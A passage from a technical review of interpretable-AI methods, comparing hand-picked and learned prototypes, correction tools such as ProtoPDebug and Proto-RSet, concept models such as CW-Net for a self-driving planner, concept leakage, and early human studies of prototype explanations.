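Automatic prototypes yield higher rewards than PW-Net in every environment, but outside Pong the differences are below 2%. In Pong the lead is large, and the wrapped agent even outperforms the original agent. However, this comparison is one of the weakest in the table because PW-Net's figure comes from the PW-Net paper, not from a new run under the same conditions.

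### Why the learned baselines fail

The last two columns are difficult to interpret, although they look like strong evidence against simpler ways of finding prototypes. In Car Racing, the jointly learned variant, which both papers call PW-Net\*, scores about 112 in one paper and −10 in the other. Both papers cite the same trained driver as the original agent, and their figures for Pong are close (8.85 and 8.64). Neither paper explains the 122-point gap in Car Racing, which must come from a difference in implementation, training or evaluation.

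Shared-PW-Net also learns its prototypes jointly with the wrapper and earns 219, so joint learning can work. Borzillo and colleagues conclude that the soft assignment of prototypes to slots and the clustering start are both essential. Their results don't show that the clustering start is essential, since six prototypes with a random start also earn 219. The score may instead depend on the soft assignment or on the limits that Shared-PW-Net places on its outputs.

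Vamshi and Yang omit the k-means baseline from Humanoid Standup and Acrobot because it produced no meaningful policies there. This failure is strange. The baseline uses cluster centres within each action class as prototypes, so with one cluster per class, the prototype is the class mean. They write in one passage that PW-Net also used class means in these two environments, where it matched the original agent, but in another that it used the states closest to idealised actions. If PW-Net did use class means, the location of the prototypes probably does not explain why k-means failed.

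Xiong and colleagues ran similar baselines for a solar power plant with battery and hydrogen storage. Their four human-designed prototypes outperformed jointly learned prototypes in all four versions of the task and outperformed k-means in three.

| Storage | Does the reward include running costs? | Human-designed | Jointly learned | k-means | Original agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery and hydrogen | Yes | 7.43 ± 3.25 | −7,738 ± 1,628 | −98.36 ± 67.68 | 12.42 |
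| Battery and hydrogen | No | 23.63 ± 1.01 | −6,979 ± 4,963 | 14.72 ± 3.46 | 24.44 |
| Battery only | Yes | 15.69 ± 0.78 | −5,055 ± 1,747 | 13.94 ± 0.72 | 14.70 |
| Hydrogen only | Yes | 7.48 ± 0.67 | −5,944 ± 3,175 | 9.38 ± 3.49 | 7.66 |

The exception is the plant with only hydrogen storage, where k-means scores 9.38 and the human-designed prototypes score 7.48. With a standard error of 3.49, the difference could easily be due to chance. The k-means policy also imitates the original agent far less closely there, with a mean squared difference of 8.44 compared with 0.13.

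Xiong and colleagues conclude that prototypes based on human experience outperform learned ones, but their experiment can't show this because the baselines differ from their method in other ways. The jointly learned variant has one transformation network instead of four. The k-means variant learns its final weights, whereas a person sets them in the main method. A reward of −7,738, where the original agent earns 12, also suggests that training failed completely, since a poor choice of four examples would be unlikely to have such a large effect by itself.

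### What preserved reward proves

Xiong and colleagues also infer from the rewards that human-designed prototypes offer more valuable insights than clusters do. But the transformation networks can adapt to whatever prototypes they are given, so a wrapped agent might match the original's reward even with poor prototypes.

The car has one left-bend prototype, weighted −1, and one right-bend prototype, weighted +1. If the original agent steers −0.5 in a new frame and the right-bend score is close to zero, PW-Net needs a left-bend score of 0.55 to match the agent, because tanh(−0.55) is about −0.5. That score corresponds to a squared distance of about 1.37. Training PW-Net to imitate the agent therefore trains the transformation network to put such frames at that distance from the prototype, whatever the prototype shows. If the engineer replaces the left bend with a straight road, the same network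 computes the new prototype's position, and training can arrange the other frames around it.

The adaptation has limits. The distance between the prototype and its own frame is always zero, so the car steers fully left in that frame, and probably in very similar ones. A simple transformation network also can't arrange the frames in every possible way. But if the straight road in the picture is unusual, the car will rarely encounter anything like it, and the wrong steering will barely reduce the reward.

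The results in the six environments fit this account. Prototype frames chosen by people match the original agent's performance in Car Racing. Stand-ins that nobody inspected, either class means or the states closest to idealised actions, match it in Humanoid Standup and Acrobot. Automatic prototypes match or beat it in all six environments. All these sets of prototypes could be good, but the results would be the same if the choice of prototypes hardly mattered.

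Other choices of prototype would separate the two explanations, provided that everything else in the wrapper stayed the same.

| Control | What it would test |
|---|---|
| A random recorded state for each prototype | Whether the choice of state affects reward or fidelity at all |
| A random state in which the agent took the matching action | Whether the situation matters, or only the action taken in it |
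| The left-bend and right-bend frames swapped, with the weights unchanged | Whether training can compensate even for a picture that contradicts its role |
| The usual prototypes without transformation networks | Whether the prototypes work in the agent's own latent space |

Each random control needs many draws, because a single random frame might happen to be a good example. If twenty random sets produced rewards of about 220 in Car Racing, the reward of 220.72 for hand-picked frames would be no evidence that they were well chosen. It would be some evidence if the random sets produced much lower rewards.

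None of the three papers reports such a control. The random initialization of Shared-PW-Net doesn't count, because training then moved the prototypes. The closest parallel is Baniecki and Biecek's bird classifiers, which lost little accuracy with car prototypes when the encoder was large.

If the prototype-based agent earns as much reward as the original, a handful of similarity scores contain enough information to drive the car, and designers can replace the original agent without losing performance on similar tracks. However, a high score for "left bend" still may not mean that the road bends left.

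### Meaning, cost, coverage and consistency

Agents earn similar rewards with either kind of prototype, so the choice between them depends on other qualities, such as how well a prototype represents its action. Vamshi and Yang asked people to rate this from 1 to 5 for each Car Racing prototype. The hand-picked and automatic frames for acceleration got similar ratings, but people slightly preferred the hand-picked frames for the other actions.

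A small advantage for the hand-picked frames is unsurprising, because people chose them to look right to other people. The automatic frames' close ratings are more interesting, because no part of the method judges how a frame looks. But the ratings measure only how well a picture matches the name of an action, not whether the frames that score highest against the picture show the same situation. Vamshi and Yang also tested whether automatic prototypes help users predict the car's failures, but they compared them with giving users no explanation, not with hand-picked prototypes.

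Shared prototypes are also harder to interpret. In a version of Shared-PW-Net with six prototypes and three slots per action, the prototype for steering left also supports acceleration, and the two for steering right also support braking. Borzillo and colleagues interpret the acceleration prototypes as fairly straight roads and the braking prototypes as approaching curves. The same frame therefore represents a left turn in one explanation and a fairly straight road in another. Both descriptions could fit a gentle left bend, but the user has to learn two roles for one picture. Xiong and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the weights by hand.

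Vamshi and Yang call hand-picked prototypes expensive, but they don't measure the effort involved, which can't be large for a racing car with four prototypes. The first stage of their own method takes about seven hours of computation, or two if parts of it run in parallel, and an engineer could probably find four clear frames sooner. Automation is more attractive when nobody can recognise a typical state, as in Humanoid Standup, where the agent has 17 controls and each state is a long list of numbers. Even then, someone who wants to understand the agent has to work out afterwards what the chosen states represent.

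Neither learned nor human-defined prototypes cover everything the agent does. With one prototype for each dominant control, Vamshi and Yang's method can't give a skid its own prototype, because it classes the skid by whichever control was strongest at that moment. People can add a prototype for a skid, but only if they think of it. Adding more prototypes doesn't always help. When Vamshi and Yang increased the number, the walker's reward rose and then levelled off, while the reward in Pong rose and then fell. They suggest that encodings of raw pixels are noisy and that the noise accumulates with each added prototype.

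Human-designed states may also lie outside the agent's experience. Xiong and colleagues, for example, pair a full battery with an empty hydrogen tank to make the case for discharging as clear as possible. If such extremes were rare in training, the encoder may represent them poorly. Recorded states avoid this risk, whether a person or an algorithm selects them.

Hand-picked prototypes don't change between training runs, but another person might choose different ones. Vamshi and Yang couldn't faithfully reproduce the original choices for two games. An algorithm is easier to repeat, but its network and proxies start from random values, so separate runs might select different states. The paper reports how much the rewards vary but not how often the method returns the same prototypes, which someone relying on the pictures would need to know.

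### Correcting learned prototypes

Designers can also combine the approaches by letting a model find prototypes and having people correct them. The interactive version of the Bayesian Case Model, an early example, lets people change a cluster's prototype or important features and takes these changes into account when it updates the clusters. When it clusters recipes, the features are ingredients, so someone who thinks beer is not essential to chili can say so directly. Image networks have no such readable features, so people have to give feedback through pictures.

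In IAIA-BL, a version of ProtoPNet for mammograms, experts mark the relevant part of an image, and training penalises a prototype when its similarity map is high outside the marked area. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022) argue in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* that this is an inefficient use of people's time, because each mask applies to only one image. In their method, ProtoPDebug, people judge whole prototypes instead.

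ProtoPDebug shows each prototype with the five or ten training images that match it best. If a match looks like a shortcut, the user rejects it, and the method adds the highlighted patch to a list of forbidden ones. Further training then minimises ProtoPNet's usual costs plus a multiple of

average over classes of (highest similarity between any prototype of the class and any patch forbidden for it)

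Users can also mark good patches, and a similar loss term keeps the prototypes close to them. The list of rejected patches stays in use, so the model can't easily relearn a rejected shortcut.

To compare the methods, Bontempelli and colleagues used images of five bird species and added a coloured square to the training images of three, with a different colour for each. The test images had no squares. With three forbidden patches, one for each colour, ProtoPDebug performed as well as a ProtoPNet trained on clean images. IAIA-BL with three masks did no better than an uncorrected ProtoPNet, and even with masks for all of the roughly 200 training images, it still performed worse than the clean model. The test favours ProtoPDebug because the squares should be ignored wherever they appear. In a mammogram, whether a patch of tissue matters may depend on its surroundings, and a mask can express that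 better than a list of forbidden patches.

With natural backgrounds, the gains were smaller. For five species that ProtoPNet often recognised by their surroundings, users needed three rounds of inspection, or about 150 judgments if they looked at five images for each of the ten prototypes per round. The average F1 score, which combines the share of correct identifications with the share of birds found, rose from 0.56 to 0.62, and the share of the prototypes' activation on the bird from 68% to 88%. Corrections sometimes led the model to a new shortcut. For example, after users rejected tree branches for one species, the model began to rely on a chain.

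On chest X-rays, ProtoPDebug raised the F1 score for recognising COVID-19 from 0.26 to 0.54. The improvement is large, but the result is still poor. If the score refers to the COVID class, a model that called every test image positive would get 0.51. In the later conference version of *Concept-level debugging of part-prototype networks*, Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues (2023) also report an online experiment in which lay people found the feedback easy to give and removed shortcuts with it.

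### Learning what people prefer

Li, Netzorg and colleagues (2024) train a second network to predict people's judgments of prototypes, so that people don't have to inspect every model. They call the method R3 (*Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining*). Online workers rated 700 pairs of prototypes and bird photographs from 1 to 5, with six workers per pair. They based the score mainly on how much of the highlighted region lay on the bird, and could add or subtract a point for how characteristic the body part was.

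Li and colleagues trained the second network, called a reward model, on 500 of the rated pairs. These few ratings were enough because the team turned them into about 49,000 comparisons between a better and a worse match. In 90.1% of the comparisons from the other 200 pairs, the model picked the match that people preferred.

R3 then corrects a ProtoPNet in three steps. It first moves prototypes towards image patches with high predicted ratings. This works for moderately good prototypes but not for one that shows only sky, because its nearest patches are also sky. If a prototype's average predicted rating remains too low, R3 samples random patches from the same class until one has a high enough predicted rating. Finally, it retrains the whole network with the original loss terms.

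With ten prototypes per species and the VGG-19 encoder, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 50.4% after the first two steps and recovered to 79.6% after retraining. Across the six networks tested, the final change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.3 percentage points to a gain of 2.0, with an average gain of 1.2. The comparison doesn't include a ProtoPNet with the same extra training but no feedback, so some of the gain may come from the extra training rather than the ratings.

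The average predicted rating rose from 0.47 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. R3 searches for prototypes with high predicted ratings, so this increase mainly shows that the search succeeded. The share of activation on the bird rose from 73% to 87%. This measure is more independent, but it is also close to what the workers were told to rate highly. Li and colleagues acknowledge that each rating covers only one photograph, so a prototype can score well even if it matches heads in some photographs and wings in others. They also warn that people may reject features that look confusing but help prediction.

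IAIA-BL, ProtoPDebug and R3 all depend on ProtoPNet's enlarged similarity maps to show where a prototype matches. Xu-Darme and colleagues found that such maps can wrongly place a prototype on the background, so people using them could reject a prototype that actually responds to the bird, or approve one that doesn't.

### Editing a set of good models

Retraining after each correction is slow and may not produce what the user asked for. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) instead introduces Proto-RSet, a method that computes in advance a large set of nearly equally good models, known as a Rashomon set. The models share an encoder and prototypes, and differ only in their final-layer weights. Each prototype can count only towards its own class, which cuts the memory required for 200 bird species by a factor of 40,000.

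Let w be the list of weights and w\* the best one. Near w\*, the training loss rises by approximately

½ (w − w\*)ᵀ H (w − w\*)

where the matrix H describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. The set contains every w for which this rise stays below a chosen limit. Removing a prototype means keeping only the models that give it a weight of zero.

Suppose two prototypes both have a best weight of 1 and usually respond to the same images, so that H has 1 on its diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. Setting one weight to zero without changing the other raises the loss by 0.5. If the other weight rises to 1.9, the loss increases by only 0.095, so the user can remove the prototype if the limit on the increase is 0.1. If the prototypes have little in common and the off-diagonal entries are 0.1, the smallest possible increase is 0.495, and Proto-RSet reports that the prototype can't be removed.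 In a real example from the paper, removing one prototype roughly doubled the weight of another.

Donnelly and colleagues tested the method with 31 lay people. They added coloured squares to the training images of 100 bird species and asked the participants to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square. On average, participants removed 80.8 prototypes in 33.6 minutes. The table shows the results of removing the participants' chosen prototypes with each method.

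| Method | Computing time | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
| Set the weights to zero | Almost none | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Set the weights to zero and retrain the final layer | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 ± 0.6 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 ± 10.4 |

Proto-RSet is much faster and more predictable than ProtoPDebug, but on average it slightly lowers accuracy, while ProtoPDebug slightly raises it. Proto-RSet removes shortcuts, but the encoder learns nothing new about birds. Retraining the final layer preserves accuracy almost as well, although it doesn't guarantee that a removed prototype stays unused. The number of prototypes people removed had a standard deviation of 44.6, even though the squares were conspicuous and everyone had the same instructions. With subtler faults, people would probably disagree even more about which prototypes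 to remove.

In a second test, Donnelly and colleagues edited a model that sorts skin lesions into seven types. They judged that ten of its 21 prototypes either missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Removing nine of these raised test accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. Proto-RSet displayed a warning against removing the tenth, and when they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

The warning is meant to protect against an unreasonable request, but it shows only that the model relies heavily on the prototype to fit its training data. A shortcut that works throughout a dataset would trigger the same warning, and the more useful the shortcut was, the harder it would be to remove. If the prototype shows something irrelevant beside the lesion, the fall to 57.9% may mean that the model has learned little about the lesions themselves. A doctor should then ask for better data or a new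 model instead of keeping the prototype.

*Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* (2023) describes switching off unwanted prototypes, but this doesn't help when one prototype mixes a useful feature with an irrelevant one. In *Personalized Interpretability*, Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues let users split such a prototype into parts that match their own understanding. The paper reports more consistent prototypes on images of birds, cars and pets, without a loss of accuracy.

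These image methods all correct classifiers. For a driving agent, a similar compromise would be to let an algorithm propose typical states and have an engineer reject or name them after looking at their closest matches. Replacing a prototype in PW-Net may change less than the engineer expects, because retraining the transformation networks to imitate the same agent can restore the old behaviour even with the new prototype in place. To correct an agent that relies on the colour of the kerb, the engineer would have to change the encoder or the behaviour that PW-Net imitates.

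## Prototypes compared with named concepts

PW-Net explains a left turn by comparing the current frame to a similar one. A designer could instead have the model name the situation using a concept, such as "approaching a stopped vehicle". A concept is a named property or type of situation rather than a particular example.

The difference matters most when two scenes have a lot in common. If a car brakes behind a white van at a wet junction, and the prototype shows another white van at another wet junction, the viewer can't tell whether the car braked because of the van, the junction or the rain. The concept "approaching a stopped vehicle" points to the van. But it doesn't show what the model treats as a stopped vehicle, so the viewer has to trust the label.

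### Concept bottleneck models

The standard way to build concepts into a model comes from Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Such a model has the form

ŷ = f(g(x))

where g predicts a list of labelled concepts from the input x, and f predicts the output ŷ from those concepts alone. For a knee X-ray, g scores ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and f turns the scores into a grade for the severity of arthritis. According to MIT's *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* (2026), human experts usually define the concepts in advance. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is just a flaw in the image can correct its score, and f then recomputes the grade. This changes a value inside the model, so it shows how the model uses its bone-spur score, not whether bone spurs cause arthritis.

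On the X-rays, concept models were about as accurate as an ordinary network. On the bird photographs also used to test ProtoPNet, with 112 attributes as the concepts, the ordinary network misclassified 17.5% of images. A concept model misclassified 24.0% when Koh and colleagues trained its two parts separately and 19.9% when they trained them together. Joint training lets the concept scores shift to help identify the species, which raises accuracy but can also change what the scores mean.

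### From PW-Net to CW-Net

Eoin Kenny and Julie Shah, who had worked on PW-Net, collaborated with the self-driving car company Motional to apply the concept approach to a real car. Their Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) appeared in *Nature* on 2 September 2026. It explains the car's planner, a neural network that encodes the scene and scores possible trajectories in its last layer, the reward layer. The car then follows the best trajectory.

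CW-Net replaces the planner's reward layer with a concept classifier and a new reward layer, and keeps the rest of the planner frozen. The classifier turns the planner's encoding into scores for concepts such as "close to cyclist", and the new reward layer uses those scores to rate the trajectories. If the new layer receives only these scores, they must differ between trajectories, or every trajectory would get the same rating.

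PW-Net divides its agent at the same point, and both methods train the new parts to imitate the original. They differ mainly in their human input. PW-Net needs only a few hand-picked frames, whereas MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that CW-Net's designers used 130 million example scenes, each with several labelled concepts. With so many scenes, most of the labels presumably came from software rather than people.

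Momchil Tomov, who works at Motional and helped design CW-Net, reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026) that its new parts changed driving capability by less than 1% in a benchmark against leading driving algorithms. The planner was an older experimental version with known gaps, which suited a test of explanations. As with PW-Net, preserved performance doesn't show that the scores are labeled correctly.

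### A phantom vehicle and an ignored cyclist

The designers tried CW-Net on a private track, with a safety driver at the wheel, in situations involving parked vehicles, a phantom stopped vehicle and a cyclist.

The car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the display showed a high score for "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle. The display was useful because it suggested an experiment: the team removed the cone, and the car still stopped. This result contradicted the driver's explanation, but it doesn't fully establish that the high score caused the stop, because something else about the place could have. A stricter test would set the stopped-vehicle score to zero in the recorded scene and check whether the planner then chose to drive on.

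In the cyclist test, the car reliably stopped when it approached a cyclist, and the driver assumed the planner had accounted for the cyclist. But the score for "close to cyclist" was low, and the driver became more cautious. Later analysis showed that the planner had chosen trajectories that would have hit the cyclist, and that a backup braking system had stopped the car. MIT News attributes the fault to a model that wasn't set up to detect the cyclist. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* more precisely reports that the car's perception system did detect the cyclist, but the experimental planner wasn't configured to use that information.

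The low score alone could not have revealed this cause, which took follow-up analysis to find. The driver would have seen the same display if the planner had taken the cyclist into account but the concept classifier had missed it. Either way, the low score gave the driver good reason to be more careful, which watching the car stop would not have done.

### The online studies

A preprint of the CW-Net paper described an online study with 120 participants, but The Rundown gives different numbers for the *Nature* version. One study in that version had nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. Another, on situational awareness, compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering, using answers from 99 people who had passed attention checks. CW-Net's designers report that the explanations helped people predict the car's behaviour, including during surprising events in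 the situational-awareness study.

This is reasonable evidence that people learn something from concepts that they don't learn from speed and steering, but weaker evidence that the concepts have to come from inside the planner. In most scenes, an ordinary object detector that displayed "stopped vehicle ahead" might help just as much. CW-Net should have a clear advantage only when the planner's internal representation differs from what is on the road, as it did at the cone. Comparing CW-Net with such a detector, especially in those scenes, would show how much of the benefit comes from explaining the planner.

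The larger study also used recordings made on public roads while a person drove the car. Nobody had to notice a mistake and take over in time, and it is still unknown whether CW-Net reduces crashes. On the project's website, the designers call CW-Net a proof of concept, tested in limited scenarios with one type of planner, and say that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities.

### What causal faithfulness covers

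CW-Net's designers call its explanations causally faithful because the planner's decisions pass through the concept scores, so changing a score can change how the planner rates trajectories. This is an advantage over a text generator that generates a plausible reason after the car has braked.

Tomov goes further and writes that if the car brakes, "it's because a given concept triggered it". The cyclist test is a counterexample, since the backup system triggered that stop. The guarantee covers the planner with CW-Net inside it, not the whole car, and doesn't automatically extend to the original planner. If the new classifier had introduced the phantom vehicle, the explanation would be true only of the modified planner. The close imitation makes this less likely, and driving past the same spot with the original planner would settle it.

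A faithful score can also describe the road incorrectly. The preprint reports 54% accuracy and 23% precision for the concept classifier, meaning that about three out of four of its positive classifications were wrong according to the labels. These figures may have changed for the *Nature* version, as the user studies did, but according to The Rundown, the supplementary results still show classification errors.

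Low precision is common when a concept is rare. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 scenes contain a nearby cyclist, and a classifier finds 16 of them but raises a false alarm in 5% of the other 980. Only about 25% of its 65 alarms are correct. A cyclist is about twelve times as likely after an alarm as before, but the alarm is still probably false. Recall, the share of real cases that the classifier finds, is more relevant to the low score in the cyclist test. A driver can infer little from a low score if the classifier often misses cyclists.

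Some errors about the road are useful to an engineer. The phantom vehicle was the most informative thing on the display, yet it would count against the classifier's precision. Accuracy measured against the road therefore can't show whether an error came from the planner's interpretation of the scene or the classifier's interpretation of the planner.

### Information the labels do not name

Even a classifier that always classifies the road correctly can produce misleading explanations, because its scores can contain information that their labels don't name, which researchers call leakage. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) demonstrate leakage with an output that should be "yes" if either of two concepts is present. For a car that should brake for stopped vehicles and for cyclists, leaky scores could look like this:

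| Stopped vehicle present? | Cyclist present? | Score for "stopped vehicle" | Should the car brake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.1 | No |
| No | Yes | 0.4 | Yes |
| Yes | No | 0.9 | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 | Yes |

The classifier is always right about stopped vehicles when scores above 0.5 count as "yes". But the reward layer can learn to brake whenever the score exceeds 0.25, and the car then brakes for cyclists who score between 0.25 and 0.5. The driver sees a low stopped-vehicle score and no apparent reason for the stop.

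Mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, makes this precise. Leakage about the output occurs when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the true label of a concept, Ĉ the model's score for it and Y the correct output. If vehicles and cyclists are each present half the time, independently of each other, the true label for "stopped vehicle" provides 0.31 bits of information about whether to brake. The scores in the table provide 0.81 bits, which is everything there is to know.

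Ordinary accuracy figures don't reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues found pairs of models that had nearly identical accuracy on both the concepts and the output but leaked very different amounts. Leakage was generally worse when training put little weight on getting the concepts right, or when the concept scores were more expressive than the yes-or-no labels. Removing a large share of the concepts increased leakage in 14 of the 15 types of model they tested.

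Some of these conditions probably apply to CW-Net. Its scores are graded, its training rewards imitation of the original planner, and no manageable list of concepts can cover everything that matters on the road. For example, a yes or no for "Approaching stopped vehicle" doesn't determine how hard to brake. The planner still drives almost as well as before, so the scores may well contain more information than their names suggest.

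Two recent tests for image classifiers could help to find out. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) compares how well one can predict the output from the graded scores and from rounded ones. CW-Net's designers could similarly round every score to 0 or 1, retrain the reward layer and measure how much worse the car drives. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains a model after randomly reassigning the concept labels among the training images, so that they no longer describe the pictures. A model that still classifies well must get its information some other way. This test showed no sign of leakage in the paper's own model, but strong leakage in a model whose final layer got class information from graded scores.

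*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage is not always a fault, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete and a model without any leakage then has to be inaccurate. For instance, if nobody labelled "scales", a concept model will struggle to recognise reptiles unless that information gets through some other way. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the model is still accurate and responds correctly when people correct its concepts, and proposes training models on corrected concepts to achieve this.

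That is a good argument for a classifier whose users mainly want correct answers and the ability to fix mistakes. It is less convincing for a safety driver who relies on the display to find out why the car stopped, because a leaky score can lead to the correct action while the display shows the wrong reason. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage may severely impair corrections when the inputs differ from the training data. Drivers most need the explanation in such unusual scenes.

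### Labels or examples

Named concepts take far more work to set up than prototypes made from a few hand-picked frames. A concept classifier needs many positive and negative examples of every concept, and somebody has to decide how near a cyclist must be to count as "close to cyclist". But one concept covers a whole type of situation. "Approaching stopped vehicle" applies equally to a bus at a stop and a van in a tunnel, which look so different that they might need several prototypes.

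Labels also let engineers check explanations on a large scale. An engineer has to judge the frames closest to a PW-Net prototype by eye, but with labelled scenes, a program can count the errors. These errors can also reveal situations that the planner fails to distinguish, which PW-Net's explanations can hide. For example, if the frozen planner encodes an obstacle and a sharp bend identically, a concept classifier will fail to tell them apart on labelled test scenes.

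Prototypes have an advantage over named concepts when nobody has named the situation. An algorithm that selects typical states may find a kind of skid that no engineer thought to label, and an engineer can recognise it from the picture. A concept display can only show situations on its list. Pictures also help viewers notice errors. If the nearest "stopped vehicle" prototype shows a row of rubbish bins, the viewer can see that something is wrong, even though the label alone would seem sensible.

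CW-Net can label a scene "approaching stopped vehicle" but can't show why it applies that label, a limitation its designers acknowledge. They propose combining concepts with prototypes. At the traffic cone, a combined display could have shown the recorded scenes that the classifier scored as most similar. If those scenes had all contained vehicles parked beside a certain kind of barrier, the engineer would have had a specific cause to test.

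### Concepts defined by prototypes

In *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026) built a similar combination for images. Their model divides an image into parts, matches each part with a learned prototype, and assigns it the concepts attached to that prototype. It then predicts the output from the concepts alone. For example, one prototype showing part of a face has the concepts "bangs", "blond hair" and "wavy hair".

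A user can list all the prototypes that carry a concept, and this list is the model's definition of the concept. If only two prototypes carry "red", the model applies "red" to parts that resemble one or the other. The model turns each prototype into an image, encodes that image again and uses only the new encoding, to prevent the prototype from containing anything that its picture doesn't show. It also rounds the concept scores to yes or no before predicting the output, which prevents leakage through graded scores.

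The table compares the combined model with an ordinary concept bottleneck model, in percentages of correct answers.

| Images | Concepts: bottleneck | Concepts: combined | Output: bottleneck | Output: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of coloured digits | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| Celebrity faces | 81.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 83.0 |
| Birds | 89.9 | 90.0 | 63.6 | 63.4 |

Adding prototypes reduces accuracy only slightly here, except on the concepts for faces. The bird result is limited evidence of this, because even the black-box network in this comparison was only 64.5% accurate. Other prototype models classify the same birds with more than 80% accuracy, and the gap between the black-box network and the prototype model could be larger with a stronger encoder.

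The clearest benefit of prototypes appeared when Colamonaco and colleagues deliberately added errors to the concept labels for the digits. Some prototypes then showed one digit but carried the label of another. These mismatches are easy to spot when picture and label are side by side, whereas an ordinary concept model has no list of labelled prototypes to check. Removing the wrong prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%, and relabelling them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%.

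More prototypes make the model more accurate but give people more to inspect, and the method depends on dividing the image sensibly. Driving would be harder still, because "approaching" describes a movement, which a single image part can't show. A prototype for that concept would have to be a short recording, and matching a new scene to it would still depend on an opaque encoder.

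## Whether prototype explanations help people

A driver who sees a prototype or a concept on a display still has to decide whether to take the wheel. Studies of how people use prototype explanations have measured four different things:

- whether people like the explanation, or say that they understand and trust the model
- whether they agree with the model about which examples are alike
- whether they can predict the model's output
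- whether they make better decisions, which includes refusing the model's advice when it is wrong

People can like an explanation, agree with it and understand it, and still be harmed by it. Suppose a forager photographs 100 mushrooms, of which 90 are edible and ten are poisonous lookalikes, and an app calls all of them edible. When the app gives only its verdict, the forager doesn't trust it much and throws away 20 edible mushrooms and eight poisonous ones. An update then adds a picture of a typical member of the edible species beside each photograph. The forager likes the pictures, agrees that the caps look alike and understands why the app calls the mushrooms edible. With the pictures, the forager throws away only five edible mushrooms, but also only three poisonous ones.

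The forager now makes 88 correct decisions instead of 78, but also picks seven poisonous mushrooms instead of two. The pictures don't help the forager spot the app's mistakes, because the resemblance that caused those mistakes also misleads the forager. A study that measures people's decisions can therefore still miss the harm if it reports only overall accuracy.

### Early studies with bird photographs

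In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran the first human studies of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. They also tested GradCAM and BagNet, which explain a prediction with a heat map. They recruited 950 people online, 50 for each of 19 studies. In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw four possible answers for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and picked the one they thought was correct.

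The participants never saw the species names, so they had to rely on the explanations and not on what they knew about birds. They also saw simplified explanations. ProtoPNet's showed the matching patches without most of the technical details, and with ProtoTree's, participants decided only the last two branching points of the tree. The table shows the results for the bird photographs.

| Method | Right predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed | Correct choice out of four |
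|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |

ProtoPNet's explanations helped people a little in telling right predictions from wrong ones. If half the predictions had been wrong, people would have judged about 60% of all predictions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They still believed more than half of the wrong predictions. With ProtoTree, they did no better than guessing. They answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple practice tree correctly, so the tree format wasn't what confused them.

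In the study by Kim and colleagues, explanations failed to expose most of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues also conclude that explanations lead people to trust predictions, even wrong ones, but the experiment doesn't quite show this because no group judged predictions without explanations. People might believe just as many wrong predictions if they saw only the computer's answer.

The last column covers only photographs that the model had classified correctly. Kim and colleagues repeated the four-way choice with wrongly classified photographs for the two heat-map methods but not for the prototype models. Accuracy with the heat-map methods fell to 26.4% and 32.0%.

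Participants still liked having explanations. Kim and colleagues asked them how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to choose it over the one they had just used. On average, they wanted it to be 6.2% more accurate for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, and 10.9% for a high-risk one such as autonomous driving. They were therefore willing to accept more errors to keep the explanations, even though they had trouble spotting errors with them. Their ratings of their own understanding dropped slightly, from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5, after they learned their scores.

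### The gap between human and model similarity

Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the model's similarity scores was 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship.

The evidence for ProtoPNet is weaker than it looks. Its scores aren't comparable across images, so Kim and colleagues used a rank correlation and treated a negative value as agreement. They got −0.25 in one task (p = 0.49) and −0.52 in the other (p = 0.12), neither of which is statistically significant. Those p-values correspond to about ten data points, and with so few, only a correlation beyond about −0.65 would have been significant. A value of −0.52 is therefore compatible both with no agreement and with quite a lot of it.

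Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, measured the gap more directly. They object that people use fine-grained rating scales inconsistently, and that ProtoPNet's rectangles often include areas the similarity map does not highlight. So they outlined the highlighted area itself and asked online workers to make simple choices between pairs, with "both" and "none" among the options. They tested six prototype models on birds, cars, and a set of dogs, cats and similar animals.

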